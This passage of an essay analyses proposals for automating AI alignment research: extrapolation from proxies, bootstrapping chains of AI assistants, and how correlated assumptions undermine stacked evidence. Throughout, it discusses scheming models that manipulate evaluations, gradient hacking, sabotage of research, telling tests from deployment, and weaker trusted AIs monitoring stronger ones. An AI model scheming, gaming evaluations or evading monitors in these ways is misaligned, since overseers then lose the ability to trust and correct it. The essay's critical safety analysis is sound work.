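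Thermometry once had a similar problem. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. He converted his readings to the ordinary temperature scale by assuming that materials kept expanding or shrinking evenly far beyond the range he could check, and his melting points for metals were far too high. Other investigators discovered the error by putting instruments that worked in different ways into equally hot furnaces. An overseer's curve beyond human ability currently has no such independent check.

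It's also unclear where the target belongs on the horizontal axis. On a proxy, researchers can measure how much better the system is than its overseer, because they can score both. If nobody can score the next model's work, researchers must estimate that gap as well as the success rate.

More capable models can do better or worse than trends on smaller models suggest. Wen and colleagues found that research directions involving reinforcement learning, or examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models, but they think these might work on more capable ones. They also expect some ideas found on small models to fail on larger ones. If a model is scheming, that is another reason to expect worse results than the trend suggests. Carlsmith says that this sort of evidence doesn't work on AIs that successfully manipulate what people learn about how they generalise. It therefore fails the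 fourth test unless something else has ruled out scheming.

### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump with a series of smaller ones, using the results of each to make the next. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a version in which people judge harder tasks with help from assistants trained on easier ones. At level two, people could use alignment research if they could confirm its flaws once an assistant pointed them out. At level three, they could use research that nobody can refute with work free of such flaws.

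An assistant helping people prove that a program has a bug may need a complicated test case, which might contain bugs too, so people may need another assistant to check it. This chain of help has to end somewhere, and Leike says the dependencies must not form a loop. He accepts that some tasks probably lie outside every level, but he hopes people will find an alignment technique inside the levels that also works outside them, much as mathematicians can prove things about a class of problems without being able to solve every problem in it.

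A technique would escape the paradox if it came with a proof that it works. If it only has a good record inside the levels, that record is the same kind of evidence as any other proxy result. People would also still have to know which tasks they can trust an assistant with.

Wen and colleagues make the related claim that solving weak-to-strong supervision "in a general way" would allow bootstrapping on problems that nobody can grade by their outcome. This is plausible, since a method that reliably gets a strong model's best judgement from weak labels could apply to any question with weak labels. But a high score on one task does not show that a method is general, as the weak results on code and at production scale showed.

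Their tests on unfamiliar data did not fully solve this problem either. On maths and coding, some methods scored well by exploiting patterns in the datasets instead of using the strong model's knowledge, and these methods also did well on the harder questions the team had held out to test generalisation. A high score was therefore not reliable evidence that a method was general, even where the team had all the answers. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets and testing on entirely new ones, which would improve the evidence but still require labels for the new datasets.

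### Ten steps and ten papers

Bowkis and colleagues describe bootstrapping as a chain of agents, each of which helps produce the evidence that the next is not scheming. If an agent will do alignment research too, its safety assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent.

Suppose that the chain has ten steps, each is sound with probability 0.95, and whether one is sound has no bearing on the others. The probability that all ten are sound is

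0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So a developer could have good reason to trust each step and still face a 40% chance that at least one is unsound. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, the developer would need each step to have about a 99.5% chance of being sound.

Shared assumptions can raise this figure for a chain. If all ten steps rest on one assumption that is 95% likely to hold, and nothing else can go wrong, the probability that they are all sound is 0.95. At the other extreme, if no two steps are ever unsound at the same time, the ten 5% risks add up to 50%, and the chain is sound only half the time. If we don't know how the failures are related, we know only that the probability is between 0.50 and 0.95.

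The higher figure has a drawback, because agents that share an assumption can't be relied on to correct one another. Thermometry improved partly because air thermometers exposed errors in mercury ones. Agent 5 might similarly find a mistake in the assessment of Agent 2, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake and reports its findings honestly. If the people who estimated the 0.95 also share the assumption, their estimate is probably too high.

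Correlation is more clearly harmful when several papers support the same conclusion, as in the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming. Suppose a paper is always favourable if the model isn't scheming, and favourable one time in three if it is. If the papers were independent, ten favourable ones would reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to 1 in 59,050, or less than 0.002%.

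Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false, and that they would then come out favourable whatever the model was like. The probability of ten favourable papers about a scheming model is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10 ≈ 0.10

and the probability of scheming after ten favourable papers is 0.10 / (1 + 0.10), or about 9%. The doubt about a single assumption has made the risk roughly 5,000 times higher, and an eleventh paper of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

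Bowkis and colleagues expect people to misjudge such correlations. Some correlations are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others come from the agents' shared training, for example from a reward model whose biases they have all picked up, or from biases common to all human reviewers. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Suppose that papers A and B each independently have an even chance of being right, and that C is right exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two papers then look unrelated, but together they determine whether the third is right.

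The correlations can also change suddenly. Researchers may reasonably assume that current models can't *gradient hack*, which means influencing their own training to steer how it changes them. If a later model learns to do it, every paper that relied on the assumption fails at once. A record of how often past papers failed together would not have helped anyone predict this.

An agent could pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to work out, but people would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would give reviewers much less to read. But the score measures whether the summary is faithful, and a faithful summary of ten papers that share a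 false assumption will probably contain that assumption.

### Using research that people can test

Carlsmith proposes automating the parts of alignment research that experiments can check, then using the results to improve how people evaluate the rest. His intermediate goal is an AI about as good at alignment research as the best human experts. He considers the objection that this is circular, since building an AI that can do conceptual research seems to require conceptual research. He replies that one wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics.

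That answers the charge of circularity, but the developer still has to know whether the AI's conceptual research is any good. Carlsmith suggests several experiments. Physicists who don't know string theory could use an AI to try to reproduce recent results that its training data did not include. Researchers could write subtly bad philosophical arguments and see whether an oversight method helps people detect the faults. They could also build a simulated civilisation, have forecasters predict its future, and then run the simulation to see who was right.

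These experiments can clearly come out badly, so they pass the second test. They don't provide evidence from tasks without answers, since someone can look up the string theory result or run the simulation. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because people agree less about the answers. He suggests narrower questions on which philosophers agree, such as whether an objection is forceful. A method that worked on physics, narrow philosophical questions and simulated politics would have a better-tested link to the target than one that worked on physics alone.

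The safety argument itself is still a hard case, because Carlsmith considers combining varied evidence into an accurate risk assessment to be at least partly conceptual work. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks no amount of work could remove the risk that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately check their progress on capabilities against objective measures such as revenue, and they can try again after a failure. For alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent. Carlsmith's target is easier to meet than this objection implies, because he only needs evaluation good enough to get expert-level work from an AI that can already do it. It is still unclear whether human judgement is good enough for that.

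He also suggests evaluating how an AI produced its work as well as the work itself. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi because few people could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligence, which could easily invent it. Similarly, if tools for looking inside a model showed what it was trying to do, people could have good evidence that it was doing its best, even on work they couldn't judge.

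This part of the proposal bears most directly on the fourth test, because training that makes an argument look better doesn't necessarily change what the tools show, though it might if developers also trained the model on the tools' readings. Evidence that a model is trying its best also doesn't show that its best is good enough. The main analysis sets scheming aside, and Carlsmith says that evaluation has to meet a higher standard once scheming is possible. The good record of human judgement in physics and biology is less reassuring in that case, because physicists and biologists have seldom had to deal with colleagues trying to sabotage their field.

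### Smaller steps

Juggins doesn't think any technical plan can avoid an untested step, and argues for making each step as small as possible. He says developers should test only models that are slightly more powerful than the last, and ideally not train a new one until they can show that the current one is adequately aligned and explain why. He also wants them to limit the damage from failures, for instance by having weaker but trusted AIs monitor stronger ones, and by strengthening cybersecurity and preparations for pandemics. He agrees with Wentworth that the danger lies where iteration fails, but objects to treating this as a fixed fact, because people can make more of the problem open to iteration.

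This plan is openly meant to shrink the gap rather than close it. Smaller steps don't automatically reduce the total risk, because it takes more of them to cover the same distance. If halving the size of a step halves its risk, ten steps with a 5% risk become twenty with a 2.5% risk, and the chance that every step is sound stays at about 60%. If halving the size cuts the risk to a quarter, that chance rises to about 78%. The plan therefore depends partly on risk falling faster than step size. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it for models beyond human ability.

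The stronger argument for small steps is that people may notice a failure, survive it and correct it. Suppose each of the ten original steps still has a 5% chance of being unsound, but developers catch and repair four-fifths of the unsound ones before they do irreversible harm. The risk per step falls to 1%, and the chance of getting through all ten rises to about 90%. Such failures would also provide direct evidence about the new model, which no proxy can.

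Taking small steps would fail if a model behaved well until it could no longer be corrected, because developers would treat its good behaviour as a reason to go further. A commenter proposed exposing models to simulated situations and options while people can still control them. Juggins thought this was worth trying but pointed out that models are getting better at telling when they are in a simulation. Small steps are also slow, and Juggins says most of his suggestions would require much less political and economic competition over AI. He says waiting as long as necessary between models is probably the most important suggestion and formidably difficult to achieve.
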